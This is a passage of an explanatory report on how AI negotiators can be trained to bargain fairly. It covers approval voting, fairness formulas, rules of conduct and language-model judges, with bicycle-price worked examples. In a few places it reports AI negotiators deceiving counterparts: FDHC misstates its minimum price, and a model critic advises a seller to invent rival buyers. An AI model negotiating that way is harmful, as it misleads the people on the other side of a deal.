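The study by Koster and colleagues is weaker evidence about fairness. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, including which would be fairer. Their answers to that question predicted their votes, but by far the best predictor was their answer about which referee would leave them better off. Koster and colleagues conclude that the voting was mostly self-interested. They did not train on the answers about fairness, so their method optimised what players wanted for themselves, with fairness as one part of it.

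### Learning without a rival or a voting formula

The researchers had supplied both the rival rule and the formula for votes, so the method still relied on some of their own choices, which it was meant to avoid. Balaguer and colleagues removed both. In their version of the investment game, each group played two ten-round games under the same rule and voted for the game they preferred. The two games differed only in how people played. A model learned from these votes which games people like, using every player's coins, contributions and payouts in every round.

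The learning algorithm then ran simulated elections between copies of the rule and adjusted the rule to win more votes. New people played under the improved version, and the cycle was repeated because people changed their behaviour as the rule changed, and models fitted to earlier games predicted later ones less well. The researchers stopped after seven cycles, which involved 1,656 participants and cost about $40,000.

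The resulting rule won 54.3% of new players' votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. If voters had no preference, chance would produce a result like this a little under 6% of the time, so the evidence that people preferred the resulting rule falls just short of the usual 5% standard. But the method arrived at a rule much like the one from Democratic AI with about a quarter as many games. The rule also became stricter with training. In one setting, the share of the fund for a rich player who contributed nothing fell from about 17% after the fourth cycle to 6% after the seventh.

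Balaguer and colleagues warn that the method suits only situations where people can safely try unfinished rules. For example, a developer could safely test a half-trained negotiator on volunteers haggling over an imaginary bicycle, but not on customers spending real money.

Both investment-game systems differ considerably from bargaining. Players made no offers or arguments and could not refuse a division, and the trained network was a referee that represented no one. If bicycle buyers voted on which of two negotiators to face again, most would presumably choose the one that sold for less, and most sellers would choose the one that paid more.

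### Reward models for statements that a group can accept

Language models bring the method closer to negotiation, because they have to find words that people with different views will accept. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, trained a model to do this. Groups of four or five people in the UK each wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit. The model read the opinions and drafted statements, and everyone in the group rated each draft from 1 to 7 for quality and for how much they agreed with it. Of the 3,211 people who took part, 1,524 contributed training data.

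The researchers fine-tuned the drafting model on statements that people had rated highly for quality. They also trained a reward model on 10,434 pairs of agreement ratings, after removing raters who gave inconsistent scores when they saw the same statement twice. The reward model takes one person's opinion and a draft as input, so it can predict that one member of the group will agree with a statement and another will disagree. For a bicycle sale, a similar model could make separate predictions for the buyer and the seller.

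When a new group arrives, the system writes 16 drafts, predicts each member's agreement with each one, and picks the draft with the highest combined score. To combine the scores, Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

group score = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α))

Here u is one person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied people. At α = 0 the group score is the plain average. At α = 1 it is the geometric mean, which ranks options in the same order as the Nash product. As α grows, the group score approaches the lowest individual score, the standard that Shea and Yu used for car sales. If u is instead each side's gain in the bicycle sale, the $60 price scores 20 at every α, because both sides gain $20. The $72 price also scores 20 at α = 0, but it scores 16 at α = 1 and close to 8 when α is very large.

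The main version of the system, which used the plain average, won more than 70% of comparisons with the same language model given only written instructions. Participants also preferred its best statement to the best of the other members' own opinions 65% of the time. In 41% of cases where a question divided a group, it produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. That figure was 32% without the reward model, which chose among drafts by predicting how much each member would agree with them.

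The drafts also depended on who was in the group. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members agreed with the statement about half a point less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. They trained it on the opinions and ratings of 2,473 people in 578 groups. It adds a second round, in which group members privately criticise the winning statement and the system revises it.

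It also combines people's judgements differently. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, and the system then simulates an election using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that would beat every other in a majority vote wins. If no draft would, because the majorities form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method compares the strength of the chains of victories between drafts. Near-identical drafts do not split the vote. Because the election uses only rankings, three members who slightly prefer one draft will outvote two who detest it.

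To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to act as mediator and write statements. They paid the mediator a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members chose the system's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The system's statements were about a fifth longer, which affected the ratings, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. In other groups, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64 to 68% of the time.

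None of these choices recorded a judgement of fairness. The researchers did ask 155 outside raters whether each statement summarised the opinions fairly, and found no clear difference between the system and the human mediators. The article's one-page summary nevertheless reports higher ratings for perceived fairness.

Drafting a common statement is easier than agreeing on a price in one way. A statement can mention both sides' concerns, and people give up nothing by endorsing it, whereas every extra dollar for the bicycle seller comes from the buyer. Both drafting systems also serve the whole group, but a negotiator that works for the seller has to weigh the group's approval against its duty to the seller. Tessler and colleagues suggest contract negotiations as a future use but did not test any.

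None of the bargaining studies described so far, including those from 2025 and 2026, trained a negotiator on people's ratings of fairness. Oh and colleagues came closest, but their raters judged which negotiation was better rather than which was fairer. The belief that training on fairness ratings would make a negotiator deal more fairly is therefore inferred from votes on shared funds and ratings of group statements.

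### When the majority is content and a minority is not

One danger of training on approval is that most people may approve of a negotiator that treats a few people badly. Suppose a seller has ten bicycles and ten buyers, each willing to pay up to $80. One negotiator charges everybody $60. Another charges nine buyers $58 and the tenth, who has no time to shop around, $78. The seller receives $600 either way. If the buyers vote for whichever negotiator gave them the better price, the second wins by nine votes to one.

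| Way of combining the buyers' views | $60 for all ten | $58 for nine, $78 for one |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1 | 9 |
| Average gain (α = 0) | $20 | $20 |
| Geometric mean of gains (α = 1) | $20 | $17.31 |
| Lowest gain (α very large) | $20 | $2 |

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They think this is less of a problem in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as the poor outnumber the rich in real income distributions. But the rich player was still a minority of one, and the rule trained on self-interested simulated players gave most of the fund to the poorer three. Real rich players responded by contributing less, which left less money for everyone, and that rule lost the vote.

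The rich player was thus protected by being able to withhold money that the others wanted. The votes show little concern for other people, since the researchers' statistical model of voting fitted the data less well when they added inequality or the other players' payouts. The tenth bicycle buyer has no comparable power, because the other nine still pay $58 if that buyer walks away.

One reply is to keep people's judgements but give more weight to the worst-off when combining them. In the bicycle example, any α above zero reverses the nine-to-one result. Bakker and colleagues tested this idea by choosing statements according to the average score, the Nash-style score or the lowest individual score. The choice of score made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the least satisfied member. They suspect this was partly because statements chosen for their average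 score already pleased dissenters more than the alternatives did. Their result is weak evidence about prices, where one buyer can pay for the others' discounts.

Giving more weight to the worst-off assumes that one person's 2 out of 7 means the same as another's, which is the kind of comparison that Nash's theory avoids. With a very large α, a single buyer who gives the lowest mark to any price above $45 could determine the price for everyone. Somebody also has to choose α, which requires a judgement about fairness that can't be derived from the ratings. The developer could let people vote on α, but then the majority would decide how much protection the minority gets.

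Another reply is to let dissenters explain what is wrong, as the Habermas Machine does. Tessler and colleagues estimated how far each statement leaned towards the minority's position by comparing its wording with the members' opinions. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised statements written after the criticisms, so the minority had somewhat more than proportional influence on the revised text. The majority still grew in more discussions (29 to 32%) than the minority did (20 to 26%).

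In a bicycle sale, the equivalent would be to ask the tenth buyer what went wrong and train on the answer. This works only if the buyer knows there is something to complain about, which means telling them that others paid $58.

The developer can also ask people which negotiator was fairer. The nine-to-one vote recorded which negotiator had served each buyer better. If the buyers saw all ten prices and had to judge fairness instead, some of the nine might decide against the negotiator that gave them a discount. Outside raters, who have no discount to protect, might do so more readily. DeepMind did not test this with any of its four systems, because it trained them on votes for a preferred game or on agreement and quality ratings. Asking about fairness would not protect a buyer who belongs to a group that most raters dislike, and averaging the answers would hide the few raters who objected.

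Koster and colleagues also mention adding constraints that protect particular groups. For example, a developer could forbid the negotiator from charging any buyer more than $5 above the average price. That would protect the tenth buyer whatever the raters thought, but the $5 limit is a written rule that someone other than the raters has to set.

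## The case for writing fairness down and using people only to check

A cap on how far one buyer's price may exceed the average is a written rule that covers one small part of fairness. Some researchers would define all of fairness in writing. They reward the negotiator according to a formula or give it rules of conduct, and they ask people only to judge the finished system.

Charging all ten bicycle buyers the same price can score better under a formula even though nine of them would vote against it. Suppose the developer scores each sale by the difference between the two sides' gains, with a smaller difference scoring better. When everybody pays $60, every difference is zero. When nine buyers pay $58 and the tenth pays $78, the differences are $4 for each of the nine and $36 for the tenth, an average of $7.20.

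A formula is also much faster than a human judge. Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trained each of their negotiators on nearly 16,000 practice bargains. A person who needed five minutes to read and judge each one would have taken more than 1,300 hours per negotiator. A formula gives identical bargains the same score regardless of their order, and the score isn't affected by a judge's own interest in getting a discount. If the score depends only on the price, a negotiator cannot improve it by sounding considerate.

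Anyone can also inspect a formula before training starts by putting in prices and seeing which score well. With a reward model, a developer can only try examples and hope they cover the cases that matter.

### Penalising the difference between the two sides

He, Chen and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to train on such a formula in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They collected 6,682 negotiations in which online workers played the buyers and sellers of real items from Craigslist, a classified advertising site. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also received a private target of 50, 70 or 90% of that price.

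Their system turns each message into a short code, such as "propose $150". A neural network picks the code for the reply, and a retrieval program finds a suitable sentence from the human conversations. The network first learned to imitate the codes of people's messages, and reinforcement learning then adjusted it towards a reward. Because the reward affects only the codes, a selfish negotiator and a fair one can use the same sentences. Keeping the reward away from the wording also prevents the language from degrading, as it did in earlier systems that learned strategy and wording together and drifted into ungrammatical or repetitive messages.

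He and colleagues trained separate versions of the negotiator on three different rewards. The selfish reward is the negotiator's own utility. A seller's utility rises linearly with the price and is 0 halfway between the buyer's target and the listing price, and 1 at the listing price. The buyer's utility is the mirror image, with 1 at the target. The fairness reward penalises the difference between the two utilities, and the third reward encourages long conversations. Failure to agree scores −1 in every version.

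Suppose the seller lists the bicycle at $90 and the buyer's target is $45, while the seller's limit is still $40 and the buyer's is still $80. If the penalty is the size of the difference, the rewards are as follows.

| Outcome | Seller's utility (selfish reward) | Buyer's utility | Fairness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | −0.78 | 0.78 | −1.56 |
| $60 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| $67.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
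| $72 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| No deal | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Here the formula scores $72 as fairer than $60, the price that splits the surplus equally, because it uses the listing price and the target instead of the two limits. If the seller had listed the bicycle at $75, the fairest price would have been $60, so a seller can raise the "fair" price by asking for more. A sale at $50 also scores worse than no sale, although it would leave the seller $10 and the buyer $30 better off.

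He and colleagues then had online workers chat with the systems, and compared the systems on task scores such as utility and on how human-like their bargaining was. The systems that chose codes succeeded at the task more often than earlier designs and bargained more like humans, which supports the researchers' separation of strategy from wording. The results don't show that people found the fairness-trained version fairer, because neither measure recorded the workers' views on fairness.

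### Searching for an equal split

Shea and Yu based their reward directly on the seller's and buyer's price limits. Their negotiator, FDHC ("Fairness-Driven Human-Compatible"), sells a used car for no less than $12,500 to a buyer who can pay up to $13,500. An equal split gives a price of $13,000.

FDHC is not given the buyer's limit, so it estimates the surplus and updates the estimate as bargaining proceeds. It starts from the price range in the car's description. After that, it aims for the midpoint between its own latest offer and the buyer's. If its own limit is higher than the buyer's offer, it uses that limit in place of the buyer's offer. If it had asked $66 for the bicycle and the buyer had offered $56, it would aim for $61.

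A language model, GPT-3.5, then suggests five possible offers. This keeps the offers close to what a person might say, since people selling a car don't haggle over cents. To choose among the five, FDHC uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores how the bargain might continue after each offer and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each step it explores the offer with the highest total of

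average value so far + c × √(tries of all offers) / (1 + tries of this offer)

where c sets how much the search favours neglected offers. With c at 1 and nine tries so far, an offer with one try gets a bonus of 1.5 and an offer with four tries gets 0.6. The values come from a neural network that estimates how well an unfinished bargain will end. This value network is the only part that Shea and Yu trained, using bargains that the program conducted with itself. When the search ends, GPT-3.5 puts the best offer into words.

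The value network learns to predict a reward that accounts for fairness. The reward is the smaller of the two gains if the seller gets at least half of the surplus, and minus that amount otherwise. For the bicycle, the reward is 20 at $60, 8 at $72 and −8 at $48. Shea and Yu wanted this imbalance because people care about their own payoff as well as fairness.

But the formula as printed also gives −19 at $59 and 0 at $40, where the seller gains nothing. Below the midpoint, the score improves as the seller concedes more. The fault probably did little harm, since FDHC's prices averaged close to the midpoint. It also shows the advantage of a written reward, because a reader can find the mistake by hand and a developer can correct it in one line.

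Shea and Yu compared FDHC with six other sellers in simulation. Each seller negotiated 100 times with a buyer played by GPT-4. On their fairness scale, 0 means an equal split and −1 means one side took the whole $1,000.

| Seller | Average price | Average fairness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $12,644 | −0.88 |
| Reinforcement learning on recorded Craigslist bargains | $13,224 | −0.68 |
| Imitation of Craigslist bargains | $12,978 | −0.59 |
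| GPT-4 | $12,968 | −0.57 |
| GPT-4 with instructions improved through self-play | $13,242 | −0.54 |
| Vicuna-13b, trained on bargains written by GPT-4 | $13,156 | −0.53 |
| FDHC without its search method | $13,042 | −0.36 |
| FDHC | $13,062 | −0.12 |

GPT-4's average price was only $32 from the midpoint, but its individual deals were far from equal. Some buyers got the car cheaply and others paid a lot, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. FDHC split the surplus exactly equally in more than half of its deals. It was bound to have some advantage on this measure, because none of the six rivals was built to aim for an equal split.

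People tested FDHC against GPT-4 only. Thirty recruits bargained with both systems and rated each from 1 to 5.

| | FDHC | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $13,032 | $12,702 |
| Average fairness, from the prices | −0.30 | −0.61 |
| "How good of a negotiator is the bot?" | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| "How human-like is the bot's negotiation?" | 3.93 | 3.97 |

Only the difference in fairness is clearly too large to be chance. The prices also show that fairness and loyalty need not conflict. GPT-4 conceded too much to human buyers, so its principal gained $202 on average, compared with $532 with FDHC.

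Shea and Yu did not ask the recruits whether either system was fair, and they excluded some of the most telling conversations, those in which a buyer walked away from a price that would still have left the buyer a gain. They reasoned that the buyer was irrational or had misunderstood, but researchers treat the same behaviour in the ultimatum game as a sign that people find an offer unfair. All the conversations excluded under this rule were with GPT-4. Shea and Yu also excluded conversations in which FDHC's software misread or misstated a price, so the results describe the method when it works.

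FDHC has another weakness as a representative. On its last turn, it offers the car for $100 above its limit or accepts anything better. This guarantees a deal whenever one is possible, but a buyer who knows about it can wait for that offer. Shea and Yu acknowledge that a buyer could exploit the strategy. They prove that FDHC will reach an equal split on average only if both sides can estimate the surplus without bias and the buyer's aims meet certain conditions of symmetry and efficiency.

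### A selfish negotiator that served its counterparts well

The results of Chawla and colleagues raise the question of whether a negotiator needs a fairness reward at all. Several of them had worked on the campsite negotiations, but this study used a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items and can score at most 10 points. Both get nothing if they fail to agree.

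To build negotiators for this game, earlier researchers had trained a model to imitate people, then had a copy of it bargain against the original and rewarded the copy for its own points. Chawla and colleagues noticed that, because nearly 80% of the human conversations ended in agreement, the imitation model had learned to agree to almost anything. In one practice bargain it accepted a deal worth 0 points to itself and 8 to its opponent. A negotiator trained against this model never learns that people may walk away.

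They tried two remedies, changing the reward and changing the practice partner, and trained a negotiator on each of the six combinations. Selfish negotiators earned their own points, and fair ones earned the value given by Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with envy and guilt weights of 0.75. For the bicycle seller, the fair reward would be 20 at $60, 14 at $72 and −10 at $48. The practice partner was the agreeable imitation model, a negotiator that had already learned to be selfish, or one that had already learned to be fair. A practice bargain that reached 20 messages without a deal counted as a walkaway, worth 0 points to each side.

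About 100 people who had no part in the training then bargained with each negotiator, one conversation per person. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they were with the outcome and how much they liked the negotiator.

| Reward | Practice partner | Person's points | Negotiator's points | Walkaways | Satisfaction | Liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.72 | 5.99 | 5% | 4.24 | 3.87 |
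| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 6% | 4.33 | 3.79 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 5% | 4.23 | 3.87 |
| Selfish | Imitation model | 4.70 | 5.58 | 20% | 3.63 | 2.93 |
| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 24% | 3.49 | 3.01 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 10% | 3.96 | 3.50 |

Counterparts scored highest against the selfish negotiator that had practised with a selfish partner, even though its reward did not count their points. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it learned from failure, because its practice partner would not give in. It earned no points by demanding everything, so it had to find offers that the other side would accept.

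Even among completed deals, its counterparts did better than those of the other selfish negotiators, so avoiding walkaways isn't the whole explanation. The negotiator could often get agreement while losing the fewest points by giving up items that it valued little. In one conversation, the person valued only the single book, at 10 points. The negotiator let them have it and took the ball and two of the three hats, which gave it 7 points.

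This seriously challenges the idea that a negotiator must have fairness in its reward to treat people well, but the selfish negotiator's lead is small. The two sides together scored 12.09 with it and 11.91 with the best fair one, a gap well within the margin of error. People were somewhat less satisfied with the selfish negotiator than with the fair ones, and liked it less, even though they scored more points with it. A developer who used people's ratings as the final check would choose a fair negotiator, while one who counted points might choose the selfish one.

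The explanation also requires several items to trade. In a bicycle sale where only the price is negotiable, there is nothing to trade. But if delivery costs the seller $2 and is worth $10 to the buyer, a selfish seller has a reason to offer it.

Including fairness in the reward put the principal at a disadvantage when the counterpart was another AI system. When the fair negotiator that had practised with the imitation model faced a selfish negotiator otherwise trained the same way, the selfish one averaged 8.67 points and the fair one 4.72. At those averages, the fair negotiator's reward is still about 1.8, compared with 0 for walking away, so the penalty for inequality did not make it refuse. Two copies of the same selfish negotiator mostly failed to agree with each other and averaged about 1 point each.

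These experiments are best treated as evidence about older systems, since the game-playing negotiators were small networks and Shea and Yu used GPT-3.5. The flaw in the training procedure could still recur with newer models, because any developer who trains a negotiator against a simulated buyer has to decide how readily that buyer walks away.

### What a formula has to know

To calculate the two gains, a developer needs both reservation prices. That is easy in training, where the developer invents them. In a real sale, the negotiator has to estimate the other side's limit, and its estimate can be far off. He et al. assumed that a seller's lowest price was 70% of the listing price. For a bicycle listed at $90, that gives $63, when the seller's true limit is $40. FDHC relies on the buyer's offers, so a buyer can lower its target price by offering less. After the seller asks $66, FDHC aims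 for $61 if the buyer offers $56, but for $55 if the same buyer offers $44.

Asking both sides to report their limits doesn't solve the problem, because a formula that rewards equal gains gives each side a reason to lie. If the buyer's limit is $80 and a seller whose true limit is $40 claims it is $60, the equal split is $70, which gives the seller a gain of $30 and the buyer $10.

Even a principal's own preferences can be hard to obtain. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models interviewed volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices, then bargained for them. A sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), had employees exchange books through AI negotiators after a five-minute chat about their reading. The negotiators' rankings of the books agreed with the participants' own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly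 because the negotiators knew too little about their principals, and less because of how they traded. A fairness formula would have divided the gains using the negotiators' mistaken estimates of what the books were worth to each person.

Choosing a formula is also a human judgement, and people disagree about which formula is fair. Chawla and colleagues set the guilt weight at 0.75, above the 0.5 at which the bicycle seller starts to prefer $60. Shea and Yu note that their method could target Nash's solution or any other feasible outcome, and that someone could adapt it for bullying.

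Supporters can reasonably reply that the designer makes this judgement once and in the open, where others can dispute it, while a reward model turns thousands of small judgements into numbers that nobody can interpret. As a middle course, a developer could fit a formula's weights to people's comparisons of fairness, much as Oh and colleagues did with comparisons of which bargain was better, and publish the result.

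### Rules of conduct and the example of lawyers

A formula that uses only prices doesn't measure conduct. In a sample conversation from Shea and Yu, FDHC rejects a buyer's $12,750 as "lower than I am willing to go", although its minimum was $12,500. The car then sells for $13,000, which gives the highest possible reward. Written rules can cover such behaviour directly. Someone selling a bicycle could instruct their negotiator never to invent a rival buyer or misstate its limit, and to ask them before accepting less than $50.

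Law and other professions already have rules for people who bargain on behalf of others. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic was looking to the legal profession. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, an account of that report, two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking said it was seeking advice from law firms on how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes. It was also examining what it calls "negotiating norms" for AI systems whose users have conflicting interests.

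Anthropic was also considering how often a negotiator should consult its principal, and how wary it should be of other AI systems without becoming paranoid. Another idea was a signed document confirming the negotiator's task and the rules it must follow. The French technology site Clubic compares this to a mandate in French law, under which a representative may act only within the authority the principal has granted. Each of these details rests on a single unnamed source, and Anthropic declined to comment. The accounts describe consultations and ideas, but do not report that Anthropic has adopted any norms or trained a model on them.

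Other professions have rules that could serve as models. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers cite these rules in their report on the book exchange, according to the Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* in Realtid, and suggest that AI negotiators may need similar certification and a test of whether they have understood their clients. However, a duty to seek the best price does nothing to protect the person on the other side of the client's deal.

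The book exchange also gives some evidence of how well written instructions work on recent models. Anthropic told half of the negotiators to be ruthless and the other half also to see that everyone went home with a book. Clubic reports that the cooperative ones accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, so the instruction changed their behaviour. But on a scale from 0 to 1, ruthless negotiators scored only 0.02 higher, while negotiators running on Opus, the stronger model, scored 0.12 higher than those on the cheaper Haiku. If that pattern holds for prices, two people whose negotiators follow identical rules could still get very unequal deals. The evidence for this is limited, because the 201 participants were colleagues giving away books and the scores relied on Claude's own estimate of what each person wanted.

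Rules also differ in how much judgement they require. A developer can check a claim about a rival buyer against the facts of the sale. But a developer who writes "do not put undue pressure on the buyer" still needs a person or system to read the messages and decide whether the negotiator argued hard for the client or pressured the buyer unfairly, a question that lawyers themselves answer case by case.

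## The case for letting a language model do most of the judging

A language model can read a seller's messages in seconds, while a person needs several minutes. Some researchers would therefore have the model do most of the judging and save people's time for the cases where it matters most.

### What 10,000 judgements cost

Suppose a developer has 10,000 transcripts of bicycle sales and wants three raters to read each one. If each reading takes five minutes and raters earn $10 an hour, the whole set takes 2,500 hours to rate and costs $25,000, or $2.50 per transcript.

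The real price may be higher, because some raters' answers are unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared how well people and language models can tell whether "they" means one person or several. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay all of them and kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. At the same ratio, the bicycle transcripts would cost about $57,000.

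Two other papers each give prices for people and models labelling the same material. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers identifying what a text praises or criticises. The model prices in the second paper are estimates.

| Task | Labelled by | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|
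| Hate speech | One person | $0.083 |
| Hate speech | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 |
| Praise and criticism | Three crowdworkers | £0.41 |
| Praise and criticism | GPT-5.2 Pro | about $0.36 |
| Praise and criticism | A model on the researchers' own computers | at most $0.0025 |

Human labels are cheap in these examples because the tasks are short. At the hourly rate for the hate speech task, $0.083 pays for about 25 seconds of work, and five minutes would cost about $1. The sentiment estimates allow about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge for their models) per example, which is enough for a long negotiation over a bicycle and the judge's instructions. At those prices, GPT-5.2 Pro could judge all 10,000 transcripts for $3,600, and the cheaper model could do it for $25 at most.

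*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* warns against treating such fees as the whole cost of annotation. A developer also needs people to write and test the judge's instructions. But human raters cost much more when a case requires expertise. *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for an oncologist's labels, and a lawyer who judged contract negotiations would cost far more than $10 an hour.

### Asking people only about unfamiliar bargains

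A developer can also save money by asking people fewer questions. Once raters have judged a hundred truthful sales at $60, the developer learns very little from having them judge another.

Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) tried this idea in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, using the game of books, hats and balls that Chawla and colleagues later used. Like Chawla and colleagues, they noted that a practice partner that imitates people has not learned how to respond to tactics missing from its data. Negotiators rewarded for their own points therefore learned to keep making the same unfair proposal.

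Their remedy was to find the bargains that were most unfamiliar to the partner and have an expert show it how to respond. For every move the negotiator makes, the partner's model can compute how likely that move was, given the conversation so far. The bargain's score is then

novelty score = lowest log-probability of any of the negotiator's moves

and a lower score means a more unfamiliar bargain. Suppose a bicycle seller asks $72, repeats it, and repeats it again, and the partner's model gives these moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.01. The score is the natural logarithm of 0.01, about −4.6. A bargain whose least likely move had a probability of 0.1 scores −2.3, so the first bargain goes to the expert before the second.

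Kwon and colleagues picked the 500 bargains with the lowest scores. In each one, the expert took over the partner's side and bargained with the negotiator to the end. The researchers added these conversations to the partner's training data, retrained the partner, and had the negotiator practise against it. The expert's annotations were demonstrations of how to reply, for example by refusing a proposal that the negotiator kept repeating, rather than ratings of fairness.

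The expert was also a computer program, which Kwon and colleagues trained to imitate a full collection of human conversations, while the negotiator and its partner started from a deliberately poor selection of them. They hope to use human experts in future and estimate that one annotation takes less than a minute. At $9.50 an hour, the rate they paid participants in their later test, 500 annotations would cost less than $80. Sending 500 of the bicycle transcripts to three raters each would cost $1,250.

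The rule selects unfamiliar moves, which may not be the unfair ones. If a seller's negotiator invents a rival buyer in every sale, the tactic soon becomes familiar and the rule stops selecting it. Even for its original purpose, the rule was useful only in some conditions, and picking bargains at random worked better when the starting data were more varied.

To test the result, Kwon and colleagues recruited 101 people to judge the finished negotiators. These people did not annotate any training data. Each person bargained with the new negotiator, the expert and three alternatives: one that imitated people, one trained only to score points for itself, and one whose training alternated between the two methods. After each bargain, they answered questions on a five-point scale, including questions about how fair the negotiator had been to them and to both sides.

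People rated the new negotiator and the alternating one among the fairest and most effective, and were most willing to let those two represent them. But the selfish negotiator did better against people than the alternating one did, measured by its own score minus its counterpart's. Kwon and colleagues point out this gap between how effective a negotiator seemed and how well it actually did. On average, all the negotiators scored fewer points than the people they faced.

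One likely reason is that the participants couldn't see what the items were worth to the negotiator, so they had to judge its effectiveness by how it behaved. They also rated the new negotiator as the biggest pushover but were still happy to be represented by it. A principal who relied on such ratings could hire a negotiator that mainly impresses the other side. High fairness ratings also don't prove that outcomes are equal. In simulated bargains, the new negotiator and its counterpart got the same score only 5% of the time, compared with 4% for the selfish negotiator and 8% for the imitator.

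### A language model as the source of the reward

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had a language model issue the rewards during training. Before training, a user explains what they want, in words or with a few examples. After each practice bargain, the system gives OpenAI's GPT-3 a description of the game, the user's explanation and a transcript of the bargain, and asks whether the negotiator behaved as the user wanted. A "yes" becomes a reward of 1 and a "no" a reward of 0.

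The researchers first trained a responder for the ultimatum game to refuse offers as a particular user would. One imaginary user refused anything below 30% of the sum, another refused anything below 60%, and a third accepted only an exact half. Because the researchers had written these rules, they could check every reward. With ten examples, GPT-3 did about as well as a small conventional model trained on the same examples. With a single example and a short explanation, GPT-3 remained accurate, but the conventional model got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points.

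GPT-3 next had to apply well-known standards, without examples, to games with four possible outcomes. The standards included the largest total, equal rewards, and the best result for the worse-off player, which Shea and Yu used for car sales. GPT-3 labelled 61% of cases correctly, compared with 19% when the instructions did not include a standard. Players trained on its labels always chose correctly for the largest total and for equal rewards. They chose correctly 75% of the time for the standard that favours the worse-off player, which GPT-3 could define only partly correctly.

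Accuracy usually fell when the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which moves. They suspect that GPT-3's training data included these famous games, where particular moves usually come with particular payoffs. A model that judges bargains could likewise do well on textbook cases and badly on unfamiliar ones.

In the last game, negotiators divided books, hats and balls, and the researchers wanted them to bargain in a particular style, such as stubborn, competitive or "push-over". For each style, they gave GPT-3 three sample bargains, each with a yes or no answer and a short explanation. GPT-3's rewards were right 90% of the time. The conventional model was right 50% of the time with the same three bargains and needed hundreds more to match GPT-3. Trained on GPT-3's rewards, the competitive negotiator finished about three points ahead of its counterpart on average, and the push-over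 about three points behind.

Kwon and colleagues also tried the method with ten real users. Each chose a style, picked three sample bargains, and said whether the negotiator had shown that style and why. The researchers trained one negotiator on these answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. Users then rated how well each negotiator matched the style they had chosen, from 1 to 5. The negotiator trained on the original answers averaged 3.72, and the one trained on the reversed answers averaged 1.56.

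This study used human judgements for training and needed only three from each user. Some users wanted considerate or compromising negotiators, but no one was asked to judge fairness, and no one rated the negotiators from the counterpart's side. The comparison was also easy, because the second negotiator had learned to do the opposite of what the user wanted. The result shows that a model judge can pass on a style that a user can explain with a few examples, but not that the judge would agree with people about which bicycle prices are fair.

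### Advice from a model critic

A model can also give a negotiator written advice. In *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, Fu, Khot and colleagues (2023) had two language models haggle over a balloon, with the seller always opening at $20 and the buyer at $10. Another model, the critic, then read the conversation and wrote three suggestions for one side. That side bargained again with the earlier conversation and the suggestions in its prompt, without any change to its underlying model.

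For comparison, Fu and colleagues wrote ten suggestions themselves and gave the seller three of them at random. The table shows average prices over 500 games.

| Seller | Before advice | After human-written advice | After the critic's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $16.26 | $16.83 | $17.03 |
| Claude Instant | $14.74 | $16.33 | $15.98 |
| Claude 1.3 | $15.40 | $16.89 | $16.98 |

The two kinds of advice worked about equally well, but the critic had an advantage because it had read the conversation it was commenting on, while the human suggestions came from a fixed list. Fu and colleagues explain that having people write three new suggestions for each of 1,500 games would have been impractical, and acknowledge that their test may underestimate human feedback.

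They measured success by price, so the advice was about getting more money, not dealing fairly. In one game, the critic told the seller to mention other interested buyers, although the game had only one buyer. A human coach might have given the same advice. But if a developer asks a model only how to get a better price, it may recommend conduct that a fairness judge is supposed to penalise. As the sellers got higher prices over several rounds of advice, more of their negotiations also ended without a deal.

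### Questionnaires answered by models

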